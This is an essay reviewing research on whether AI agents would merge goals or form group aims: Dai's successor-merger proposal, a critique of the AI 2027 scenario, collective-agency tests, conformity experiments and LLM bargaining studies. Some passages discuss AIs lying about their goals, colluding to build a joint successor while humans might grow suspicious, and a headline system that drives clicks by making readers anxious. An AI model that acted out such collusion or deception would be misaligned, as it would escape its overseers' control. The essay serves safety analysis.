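The successor AI that Dai describes avoids the problem in Ngo's marriage analogy because it has no interests of its own. But the agents would still have an incentive to lie about their goals before the merger, and a successful lie would affect how much weight the successor gave each agent's goals for as long as it ran. Supporters of merging would say that AIs could inspect each other's goals instead of asking about them, so the strength of Ngo's argument depends partly on how well they can do this. If they can't, a coalition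 that periodically reviews its members' shares may be safer than one final deal.

### Doubts about the deal in *AI 2027*

Gatlen Culp applies several of these doubts to the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which the American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, jointly build a successor. In *AI-2027 Response*, he accepts that both might gain from cooperating. He gives about a 70% chance that DeepCent could do enough damage, for example by persuading China to bomb American data centres, to make Agent-5 prefer a cost-free deal. He says his probabilities are intuitive guesses. His main doubt is whether the AIs could carry out and enforce the deal.

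A lead of a few months could make Agent-5 far more intelligent than DeepCent. DeepCent would then struggle to tell whether the successor served both of them. Culp compares this to the market for used cars, in which buyers who can't recognise a bad car won't pay full price for a good one. To cover the risk that the successor wouldn't serve it, DeepCent might demand more than Agent-5 would accept.

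Building the successor would also take time, during which humans might become suspicious or another developer might produce a stronger AI. Culp guesses there is a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them accurately. He also doubts that its predecessor, Agent-4, would have been willing to build Agent-5 so quickly, because it would have risked replacing itself with something that didn't share its goals. An AI with this concern would have even more reason to distrust a successor it designed with a rival.

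Culp suggests a simpler contract, which he compares to Russian roulette. Suppose open conflict would have a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control, a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent in control, and a 50% chance of destroying both. They could instead agree to a lottery with an 80% chance of deleting DeepCent and a 20% chance of deleting Agent-5. Each would double its chance of taking control, and the winner would keep its original goal, so no compromise goal would result. But Culp sees a commitment problem here too, because no stronger third party exists to make sure the loser is deleted.

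The merger side can answer that a jointly built machine could serve as the third party. Culp's numbers also make a deal more attractive than he suggests. If both AIs value control linearly, Agent-5 expects 40% from a conflict, so it could promise DeepCent up to 60% of the successor's weight and be no worse off. DeepCent expects only 10% from a conflict, so it would gain from accepting that promise if it thought Agent-5 was more than one-in-six likely to keep it. But an Agent-5 that planned to cheat could promise 60% just as easily, so a generous offer wouldn't give DeepCent any reason to trust it.

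## The view that group aims arise without any bargain

Any bargain faces some version of DeepCent's problem with trusting Agent-5. On the fourth view, most group aims will arise more easily, without a bargain. Agents that work together need some routine for making decisions, and they react to what the others do. Both the routine and the reactions can give a group an aim that nobody proposed. Agents can vote or copy the most popular choice without trusting each other.

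### A conclusion that every member rejects

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied how a group's decisions can differ from its members' views. Their central problem, the discursive dilemma, arises when a group votes on the reasons for a decision instead of on the decision itself.

Suppose three agents must decide whether to move a company's records to a new database. They agree that the company should move the records if, and only if, the old database is failing, the new one is secure, and the budget can cover the move.

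| | Is the old one failing? | Is the new one secure? | Is the move affordable? | Should the company move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the agents vote on the three premises, each passes by two to one, and the group moves the records although every member thinks this is a mistake. If they vote directly on the move, the group leaves the records where they are, but it has then accepted three premises and rejected the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. When questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group opinions for every combination of consistent opinions the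 members might hold.

The three purchasing agents in the earlier example wanted different machines. Here, the agents may all have the same goal and disagree only about the facts, so giving them the same values wouldn't prevent the problem.

The full dilemma needs an unusual pattern of disagreement. If each agent independently has a two-thirds chance of accepting each premise, then only about 2% of the time will a vote on the premises adopt a conclusion that all three agents reject, but about 20% of the time it will adopt one that at least two of them reject. Copies of one model would often reject the same premise, which would then fail. Agents with different training are more likely to have different doubts, so the dilemma should matter more for them.

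The agents could protect themselves by letting any member veto the final decision. This would work well in the 2% of cases where everyone objects, but it is less likely to work in the other cases, where one agent likes the result and can insist that the group follow its own rules.

### A test for whether a group is one agent

A group that made one odd decision about a database would hardly count as an agent with its own goal. List and Pettit argue that a group can be an agent if it has something like beliefs and motives and can act on them, even if its members don't share them. Jørgensen and colleagues use a test that depends only on behaviour.

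The test compares two models of the same situation. The detailed model includes every member, with its own preferences and way of choosing. The simple model replaces the members with a single agent that has one utility function. A translation matches each change in the detailed model to a change in the simple one. The group passes if changing the detailed model and letting the members respond always gives the same result as making the matching change to the simple model.

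These changes, or interventions, are essential because almost any goal can fit a group that always does the same thing. A stone, for example, maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same value. The researchers therefore call something a non-trivial agent only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances.

Their actor-critic example shows how a group can pass even though no member has the group's goal. Suppose a website's software chooses between a calm headline and an alarming one. The alarming headline makes 70% of readers anxious, and the calm one makes 20% anxious. Anxious readers click 90% of the time, and other readers click 10% of the time. The critic, which only tries to predict clicks accurately, scores the alarming headline at 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and the calm one at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the actor picks the alarming headline.

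If readers change so that anxious ones click 10% of the time and the rest 90%, the critic's scores become 0.34 for the alarming headline and 0.74 for the calm one, and the actor switches to the calm one. A single agent that wanted clicks would have made the same choices as the actor in both cases, and would do so whatever the numbers were.

A standard incentive analysis, applied separately to the actor and the critic, suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the readers' state of mind, but the whole system does have one. A developer who audited only the parts could therefore approve software that gets clicks by making people anxious.

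Sharing a goal, however, isn't enough to pass. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 points if they both choose 1, 1 point if they both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. If both have settled on 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent would always choose the pair worth 2 points, so the simple model misses one of the two ways the game could end. The pair would pass if each agent chose on the assumption that the other would adapt to its choice. Whether two agents can be treated as one agent can therefore depend on how they reason about each other, even when they want the same thing.

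### Voting rules and predictable groups

The pollution simulation applied the test to five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, ranging from 99 to 412 per country. Each citizen benefited from their own country's pollution up to a point and was harmed as total world pollution rose. The researchers changed how much individual citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and recalculated how every country would vote.

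They then modelled each country as one agent. They trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, on 1,000 sets of changes to learn how the citizens' new preferences should alter their country's utility function. The researchers tested it on 500 other sets and compared it with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before any changes.

| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
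|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule extends the auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Citizens report their preferences, and payments make it in their interest to report honestly. Each country then chooses the pollution level with the highest total utility for its citizens, so it maximises the sum of their utilities by design. The 95.0% figure measures how well the network learned the translation, and is unsurprising as evidence of collective agency.

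The median result is more informative because the median rule does not add up utilities or involve negotiation, yet each country behaved almost as if it had stable preferences of its own. Citizens also had to accept the result, so the country's apparent goal could be one that many of them would have refused in a bargain.

The random dictator rule fails because no single utility function predicts a country's choices from one vote to the next. In any one vote, the country does exactly what one citizen wants, so it is as goal-directed as that citizen, but the next vote may follow someone else. AI agents that let a random member settle each question would likewise pursue one member's goal after another without forming a group goal.

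Jørgensen and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and chose simplicity over realism. Their citizens always respond optimally to one another, whereas real language-model agents don't. The researchers suggest using the test on groups of such agents, where it might reveal whether two AIs that are supposed to argue against each other are pursuing a shared aim.

### Discussion that moves a group's values

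Discussion alone can also lead language-model agents to a position that none of them started with. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave moral dilemmas to six models: GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and three from the Qwen family. Each model first worked alone, rating from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Then two or three copies of the same model discussed the dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to reach a consensus, and each copy gave a final rating in private.

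Overall, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.4 times as high in groups as for single agents (a log-odds effect of 0.31). The increase came from personal dilemmas, such as pushing one person to their death to save five, where the odds were about 1.8 times as high (a log-odds effect of 0.59). When the harm was less direct, as in flipping a switch, the ratings didn't change significantly. Pairs and groups of three shifted by similar amounts.

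The odds rose about fivefold for Gemma 3 and more than threefold for Qwen3, but only about 1.8-fold for GPT-4.1. The shift for GPT-4.1 was statistically significant only in groups of three.

In one discussion, two agents considered a wartime parent who must choose which child to hand over for lethal experiments, or lose both. They began with ratings of 2 and 3. Each then praised the other's reasoning and raised its own rating a little, until both had reached 6, and one of them privately gave a 7. A bargain would have settled between the two starting ratings. Bargaining theory doesn't predict this kind of result, because neither agent had an interest to defend or anything to lose if the talks failed.

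However, AI groups don't always become more utilitarian than their members. On a separate set of questions, groups of Qwen2.5 agents became less willing to endorse harmful actions for a greater good, and GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 groups became less willing to endorse harmful inaction. Testing a model alone can therefore give a misleading picture of how its copies will judge a case together.

Keshmirian and colleagues didn't mix models within a group. On the personal dilemmas, single agents' average ratings ranged from 2.66 for GPT-4.1 to 3.56 for QwQ, one of the Qwen models. A mixed group would start with more disagreement, which might hinder the discussion or give it more arguments to build on. The researchers call for work on how a group's make-up affects the shift.

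### Conventions in large groups

A group can converge without discussion. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied whether language-model agents would agree on an arbitrary choice when nobody asked them to. Each agent began with one of two options. Then, one at a time, agents saw all the others' choices and chose again. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* adds that the agents had no memory of earlier rounds and that the experiment used ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families.

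Most models tended to pick the more popular option, and the researchers call the strength of this tendency the majority force. A fairly small difference in this strength can decide whether the group reaches a consensus. Suppose 60 of 100 agents hold the first option. If an agent that sees this split picks the first option 70% of the time, the majority will tend to grow until everyone agrees, but if it does so only 55% of the time, the majority will tend to shrink towards an even split.

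The majority force weakens as groups get larger, so each model has a critical group size above which agreement becomes practically impossible. This size grows rapidly with the model's abilities, and for the most advanced models it exceeds 1,000 agents, which is larger than most informal human groups. The study gives one majority force for each model, which implies that each group consisted of copies of a single model.

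In the word-matching game that Flint and colleagues studied, by contrast, larger populations settled on one word more predictably. The results probably differ because Flint's agents met in pairs and remembered only their own encounters, while De Marzo's saw the whole group at once. An agent in Flint's game therefore had much the same experience in a population of ten or a thousand. With either design, a developer who tested only five agents could be badly wrong about how fifty would behave. Flint sees no reason to think that collusion, deception or cooperation would be immune to such effects.

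An earlier version of the word-matching game, also with copies of one model in each population, produced strong group preferences even when the agents had none individually. The Independent quotes Andrea Baronchelli, the study's senior author, as surprised that bias "can emerge between agents" through their interactions alone. The researchers also found that a committed minority could make the whole population change its convention simply by never changing its own choice. In a bargain, by contrast, an agent's influence depends largely on what it could get without a deal.

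The choices in all these experiments mattered little or not at all to the agents. The majority force might be much weaker if following the crowd meant abandoning a user's instructions. The results are stronger evidence about how a group picks one of several acceptable aims than about whether it could adopt an aim its members oppose.

### Coordination and conformity

Members of a group may converge, but they may also take on different roles that fit together. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for such roles in a guessing game. Ten GPT-4.1 agents each proposed a number, and the total had to match a hidden target. They couldn't communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten reacted in the same way, the total would overshoot in one direction and then the other, so they needed to respond differently from one another.

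Riedl's test measures whether the agents' guesses together predict the group's future better than they do separately. For example, if a light comes on only when two coins show the same face, neither coin alone helps predict the light, but the two together predict it perfectly.

Riedl found evidence of such joint information by pooling 600 groups. In the first version of the test, only about 3.5% of the groups passed individually at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. Changing the prompts made a more striking difference. In a third of the groups, each agent had a fictional personality and an instruction to think about what the others might do. The guesses of any three agents tended to predict the group's next error in these groups, but not in groups with personalities alone or with neither.

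The instruction made the groups more coordinated but didn't significantly raise their overall success rate. Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using one model per group. The three larger models gave broadly similar results, while a small Llama model mostly failed to coordinate. Some groups of Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning about one another. The agents all had the same goal from the start, so the experiment measures how well a group works together and can't reveal a new aim. It shows that a line in a prompt can change how a group behaves even when its members can't communicate.

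In its August 2026 experiments, Anthropic found a simpler route to common behaviour than bargaining, because similar agents make similar choices. When 30 agents running on the same model began building a game together, 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name. In another experiment, Claude agents in a swarm could each build anything impressive, and more than half chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have talked to each other and divided up the work.

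This tendency can produce results that no agent wants. Agents that shared a limited system for running jobs each tried to get ahead by sending requests up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. The resulting congestion wasn't a group aim. The swarm would fail the collective-agent test, because a model of it as one agent trying to get its jobs done would have predicted the opposite. The sellers who matched prices without communicating are a better candidate for having a group aim, because a single agent seeking high profits would also have kept prices up.

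Anthropic used only Claude models and expects real-world agents to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models.

### Drexler's case for separate services

The engineer Eric Drexler argued that even a very capable collection of AI systems need not become an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Together they could do everything a single general agent could, but the collection would have no goal of its own. Drexler also thought that developers could prevent collusion by varying the systems' training, information and tasks. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the safety of this arrangement depends on stopping unwanted collective agents from emerging.

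Several of the results support Drexler. Two agents with identical goals can fail to act as a single agent, and so can a country ruled by a random citizen. The convergence in the other experiments occurred in groups of copies or closely related agents, which have the kind of similarity Drexler wants to avoid. None of these studies has shown that differently trained agents would converge as easily.

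Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that helps his case. Under certain conditions on how the two models correspond, a group whose members never adjust their behaviour can't be a non-trivial agent. In the headline example, if the critic's scores had never changed, the actor would have kept choosing alarming headlines after readers stopped clicking on them, and the software would no longer have behaved like an agent that wanted clicks. But developers could rarely rely on this guarantee, because most services are valuable because they respond to new information.

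Drexler's argument is weakest where it relies on diversity for protection. The actor and the critic have separate tasks and no common goal, yet together they form a system that pursues reward. The 1,000 citizens had varied preferences, but median voting still made their countries behave much like single agents. Both results depended on how one part's output affected another's choices. A firm could buy every service from a different developer and still connect them so that one proposes actions and another scores them.

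Drexler is therefore right that services don't have to form a unified agent, but using different models doesn't guarantee that they won't. Developers would also have to examine the connections between the services.

### Whether more capable agents would object

Supporters of the bargaining views can reply that drift is a weakness of present agents. A capable agent would notice if a group's aim left it worse off than no deal, and would then leave or demand new terms. On this view, aims nobody designed would last only where the members didn't mind them, as with the choice of a word, or didn't realise what was happening.

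Another of Anthropic's experiments gives this reply some support. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that, combined with the others', favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, but groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. The less capable groups usually chose options that their own members would have rejected if they had pooled what they knew.

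However, De Marzo and colleagues found that more capable models can follow a majority in larger groups, so greater capability may make some kinds of drift more common. Capable agents also have reasons to accept a procedure that sometimes goes against them. Leaving the group may make them worse off, and bargaining over every decision would take time. They might find it easier to agree on a voting rule than on an aim, because none of them would know in advance which votes it would lose. Such a rule could bind them for thousands of decisions, including some whose combined effect none of them would have accepted as a deal.

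## Whether AI systems have goals definite enough to combine

An agent can object to a group's aim only if its own preferences are steady enough for it to tell a good deal from a bad one. Merging goals requires more, because Harsanyi's theorem adds up the members' utility functions, and developers don't write a utility function into a language model. They train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve, and any goals it picks up are somewhere in them.

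### Dai's answers to the objection

A reader of Dai's 2019 post raised the problem that even if an advanced AI behaved as though it maximised a utility function, the function might be encoded in a neural network in a form that is hard to write down. Another critic thought that if AIs had no explicit utility functions, predicting that they would merge their utility functions was not much better than predicting that humans would merge theirs.

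Dai answered that the AIs wouldn't have to write anything down. Each could isolate the part of its network that encodes its values, and a successor could maximise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. Setting the weights would be harder, and Dai accepted that the AIs would probably have to look inside the two parts to do it, since the outputs alone don't determine how much each side should count.

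An AI's values might be too entangled with the rest of its network to separate. Dai saw no reason why other AIs couldn't have separable values and be nearly as intelligent, in which case they would outcompete it because they could merge. But Dai gave no evidence that an AI could have separable values without losing much intelligence. Dai also thought that self-improving AIs would probably end up with explicit values, which are easier to protect from drift and manipulation.

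Another answer does not require utility functions. The AIs could negotiate over what a successor should value and then build it together, which Dai loosely compared to a couple having and raising children. This avoids the objection but weakens the prediction, because the successor might be a compromise only in the sense that a coalition government's programme is one. It would not necessarily maximise a weighted sum of the original AIs' goals. Dai expected AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers, to find all of this easier, and thought that was bad news for humans.

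### Inferring utilities from choices

Economists can infer a utility function from choices if the choices are consistent enough. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried this with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each model had to choose between two outcomes at a time, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers then gave each outcome an average utility and a spread, chosen so that the gaps between outcomes best predicted the model's choices.

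Consistent preferences don't form cycles, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average of its prizes' utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem assumes each member of a group does. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

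GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced this ranking. They had GPT-4o compare lives from the same 11 countries in pairs on a four-point scale, and it again valued them unequally. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair.

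Valuing all lives equally is consistent, so this result doesn't show that GPT-4o's preferences are incoherent. But two reasonable ways of asking gave two different utility functions, and an agent bargaining on GPT-4o's behalf would have to know which one to use. Khan and colleagues also found that trivial changes to a survey, such as listing the options in reverse order, often moved models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

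In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) looked for trade-offs instead of rankings. Eight models played a game in which choosing 3 earned the most points but also brought a penalty, such as shutdown or reduced computing power, rated from 0 to 10 in severity. (In one version, choosing a lower number earned free time instead.) A model with goals concerning both points and penalties should give up the points once the penalty was severe enough. Of 48 combinations of model and consequence, only five showed a coherent pattern of this kind, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off. Some of those 26 may still reflect a consistent goal, because the prompt told the models to maximise points, and a model that did so at every severity would also show no trade-off.

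### Newer tests with real tasks

A model can say what it prefers without having to act on it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) therefore had 20 models from ten providers choose between questions or between pieces of professional work, and then work on the one they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious jobs, such as alphabetising long lists, and questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't like.

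More capable models had fewer circular preferences over questions (a correlation of −0.67). Excluding models that strongly favoured an option because of its position on the page weakened that correlation to −0.60, and the trend for professional work was no longer statistically significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results, because a model that switches its choice when the options swap places is inconsistent whatever the reason. Either way, the evidence that capability makes models more consistent is stronger for questions than for professional work.

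A consistent ranking might still have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices among outcomes such as policies and lives saved in different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges who couldn't see the prize favored entries written for high-ranked outcomes only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Entries written under a plain instruction to try hard won 76.8% of their comparisons, so the models had room to improve.

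This gives reason to doubt that present models would bargain in earnest, because a bargain works by offering each side something it wants. However, the experiment measured effort, and a model might work equally well for any client but still prefer some deals to others.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues inferred language models' goals from medical decisions. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. Together, the answers show how heavily the model weighs each kind of mistake. For example, if deferring is not an option, a model that treats a missed illness as nine times worse than a false alarm should diagnose at any probability above 10%. The models' decisions were substantially but imperfectly consistent with a single set of weights.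 When asked to state those weights, every model struggled to give figures that matched its decisions. Such a model could misreport its goals in a negotiation without intending to deceive.

Agents that act for users have another difficulty, because the preferences they bargain with belong to someone else. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), six models read a person's description of what they wanted in a flight, a flat or a hotel and estimated figures such as how much the person would pay. No single utility function could reproduce any faithful summary of these figures. Two agents could each follow a sound bargaining procedure and still reach a poor deal for their users because the figures they started from were inconsistent.

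*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that tests of this kind are useful for diagnosing a trained system but aren't evidence of a stable utility function, since the results vary with the prompt, model, version and subject. That seems right for present models. Within one format, the best models rank outcomes consistently enough for bargaining theory to apply, but nobody has found a single ranking that holds across formats and also guides what a model does.

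### Looking for values inside the network

Dai's proposal to isolate the part of a network that encodes its values is now partly testable. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to two open models' choices among thousands of tasks. They then found a pattern of internal activity that predicted the utilities of new tasks, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.94 in the two models. When the smaller model, Gemma 3, chose between two tasks, strengthening the pattern for one and weakening it for the other moved the chance that Gemma would choose the first from about 1% to about 99%.

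But the values this pattern reflected depended on the character Gemma was playing. Harmless tasks normally scored higher on it than harmful ones, but the order reversed when a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. The researchers looked for preferences underlying all the characters and found no clear sign of any. If two AIs extracted this component and gave it to a successor, they would therefore pass on a way of registering approval, but the successor's goals would still depend on which character it was playing.

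Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, asked whether a model trades off its values along a common internal scale. In five fairly small models, a single axis helped predict which of two values would win in a conflict, even for pairs the researchers left out when they built it. Its average score ranged from 0.69 to 0.81, where guessing scores 0.5. It worked best when one of the values was helpfulness or the user's autonomy, and worse when two protective values conflicted, such as privacy and fairness. A faithful merger of agents' goals would have to account for those finer trade-offs too.

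### How the preferences of different developers' models compare

Several studies suggest that models from different developers have much the same values. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, which they attributed to overlapping training data. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared how often ten models favoured each of ten basic values across 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and found correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models. Each model's questionnaire answers about its values matched its own choices much less closely, with an average correlation of 0.32, compared with 0.41 for humans.

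These near-perfect correlations are compatible with the many disagreements that Zhang and colleagues found, because two models can favour honesty equally often over thousands of dilemmas and still disagree on the hard cases. Differences between developers don't fully explain those disagreements, since they found that models grouped less clearly by developer on business effectiveness, personal wellbeing and social equity than on other values.

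Agreement also falls when models have to do real work. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the typical correlation between two models was 0.79 for types of question but 0.5 to 0.6 for types of professional work, and for a few pairs it was close to zero. With free time and software tools, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended towards mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

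Nearly all the models in that study liked technical work and disliked real estate, so two of them dividing a list of jobs would compete for the same ones.

Models may also differ in the form their values take. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) examined 54 runs in which models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Grok, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 listed safety as a value. The Claude models treated it as an operating limit, and Claude Sonnet never listed it as a value in nine runs. A weighted sum of goals does not naturally represent a limit, because a large enough gain on the other goal could outweigh breaking it. Agents with such limits would have to write them into a deal as separate rules.

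### A committee whose members hold vetoes

A system can also have consistent but incomplete preferences, meaning that it doesn't rank some pairs of options. Such a system has no single utility function. John Wentworth, who studies the theory of agents, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that if its preferences aren't circular, it behaves like a committee whose members each have a utility function and act only by unanimous consent.

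Suppose A and B share a database that can have one of three layouts, and either can veto a change.

| Layout | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 2 | 1 |
| Updated | 3 | 2 |
| Rewritten | 1 | 3 |

Agents A and B would both move from the old layout to the updated one. But A vetoes any move to the rewritten layout, and B vetoes any move away from it, so when the choice is between the rewritten layout and either of the others, the pair keeps the one it already has. No utility function can represent these preferences. It would have to give the rewritten layout the same value as each of the other two, which would make those two equal, but the pair prefers the updated layout to the old one.

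Wentworth gave financial markets as a real example. Each trader may have a utility function, but what the market as a whole will accept depends on how wealth is distributed among them. AIs that divided resources and traded would form the same kind of group.

Four years later, John Wentworth changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argued that the members of such a committee would gain by signing a contract that fills in the missing preferences. Suppose the pair is equally likely to have the old layout and be able to switch to the rewritten one, or to have the rewritten layout and be able to switch to the updated one. If both agents keep their vetoes, the layout never changes, and the average value is 1.5 to A and 2 to B. If both give up their vetoes in advance, the averages rise to 2 and 2.5. The pair then ranks updated first, rewritten second and old last, the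 same order that an equally weighted sum of their values gives.

The contract may need a lottery. If the second situation arises three times as often as the first, B averages 2.5 with vetoes and 2.25 without them, so it would refuse. But B could agree to a draw at the start that gives it a one-in-three chance of losing its veto. The rewritten layout would then be as common as before, and the updated layout would replace the old one. B's average would rise from 2.5 to 2.75, and A's from 1.25 to 1.5.

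Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of utility maximisers has an incentive to become a single utility maximiser. They list several gaps in the argument. Two members may disagree about which offers are likely to come, so there may be no odds that suit both. The value of an option can change as time runs out or news arrives, so the contract would have to cover a whole policy. The members also have to agree on one contract among many, so the bargaining could break down.

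Critics dispute the step from incomplete preferences to a committee. A single agent may leave options unranked because it lacks information or hasn't had time to work out an answer, and it then has no members who could gain by trading vetoes. One critic also gave a formal result showing that such an agent can choose so that no other sequence of actions would predictably be better by its own standards. This matters for safety because the philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using unranked options to build AIs that don't resist being shut down.

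This criticism is strong against the claim that one AI must end up with a complete utility function. It is weaker against groups of AIs, which actually have separate members. But if each member's own preferences have many gaps, the first part of the argument fails too, because the contract needs members who can say what they would gain.

### Why averaging two networks doesn't average their goals

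Engineers already merge language models by averaging their parameters, which can look like a working merger between AIs. These parameters are often called weights, but they are unrelated to the weights in a compromise utility.

Averaging two AIs' parameters can give a different result from averaging their scores. Suppose a network has two parameters and scores an outcome by multiplying the number of paperclips by both. One AI has the parameters 1 and 1, and another has −1 and −1. Both score an outcome at its number of paperclips, so they have the same goal. Averaging their scores preserves that goal, but averaging their parameters gives 0 and 0, so the merged network scores every outcome at 0.

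Parameter averaging works best on models that started as copies of one network and then had different further training, because their parameters still play similar roles. Even then, the merged model can perform worse than the weighted average of its parents' scores. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes merging a model trained to predict which images people prefer with the general model it came from. At intermediate mixes, the merged model scored above that average at predicting preferences but below it at understanding images.

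Averaging two specialised models in a given proportion doesn't reliably balance their objectives in that proportion. According to *Bone Soups* (2025), earlier methods gave a user who wanted a 60-40 balance between two objectives a 60-40 average of the two specialised models. The paper's own method calculates different proportions to get closer to the requested balance. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that if the specialised models differ too much, their average can do badly on every objective.

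Some newer methods handle conflicts one parameter at a time. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a technique called TIES-Merging for models trained on conflicting values. Where training pushed the same parameter in opposite directions, TIES-Merging keeps the dominant direction and discards the other, whatever share the parties had agreed. *MAPES* (2026) argues that such methods rely mostly on the size of a change, which doesn't show whether the change serves a value. Its method first estimates which changes would make the original model favour each value, then uses those estimates to merge the models. It also requires that the models were all trained from the same original model.

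Agents from different developers generally do not derive from a common original model, and their networks may not have the same number of parameters. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) averaged models of different sizes, but only within Alibaba's Qwen family. Adding a small proportion of one model to another worked best, and gains on some tasks came with losses on others.

Training one model on a weighted sum of two reward signals, which averages scores instead of parameters, is closer to Dai's idea. Two AIs could each score a successor's behaviour during training, and the successor would learn to earn a high combined score. However, the successor would still be a trained network, so the two AIs would have to find out whether it had learned their goals or only how to score well.

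## Whether differing AIs could reach a deal and check it

Two AIs would have to agree on what to teach a successor before they could check what it had learned. Experiments on bargaining between language models are mostly about prices, which are much simpler than a compromise goal, but they show how often current agents reach a deal and which side gets more from it.

### Bargaining over a price

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, so 16 of the 25 pairings were between models from different developers. The buyer had a secret maximum price and the seller a secret minimum, and they had up to ten rounds to agree.

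For 400 of the 600 items in each pairing, the buyer's maximum was above the seller's minimum, so both could gain from a deal. The models' average deal rates for these items ranged from 86% to 98%.

Neither side would gain anything without a deal, and every dollar counted equally, so Nash's rule predicts an equal split of the gains. The actual splits were often far from equal. On average, o3 took 77% of the gains as a seller and 47% as a buyer, while Gemini 2.5 Flash took only 24% as a buyer. Sellers named the first price, which gave them an advantage, but this can't fully explain the uneven splits, because two copies of DeepSeek-V3 split the gains almost evenly. If models like these haggled over a successor's weights, the result would depend partly on how well each one haggled.

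The most demanding model, o3, also closed the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum price and then lowered its asking price quickly. Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest but had the lowest deal rate.

These models date from 2025. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, paired newer ones from different developers (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max) and concluded that a model's bargaining advantage depends on its opponent. All 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement.

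In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bargained over real goods for 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents negotiated for a week without consulting anyone. In the market whose trades the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, so an agent can reach a deal easily and still misjudge what its user wants.

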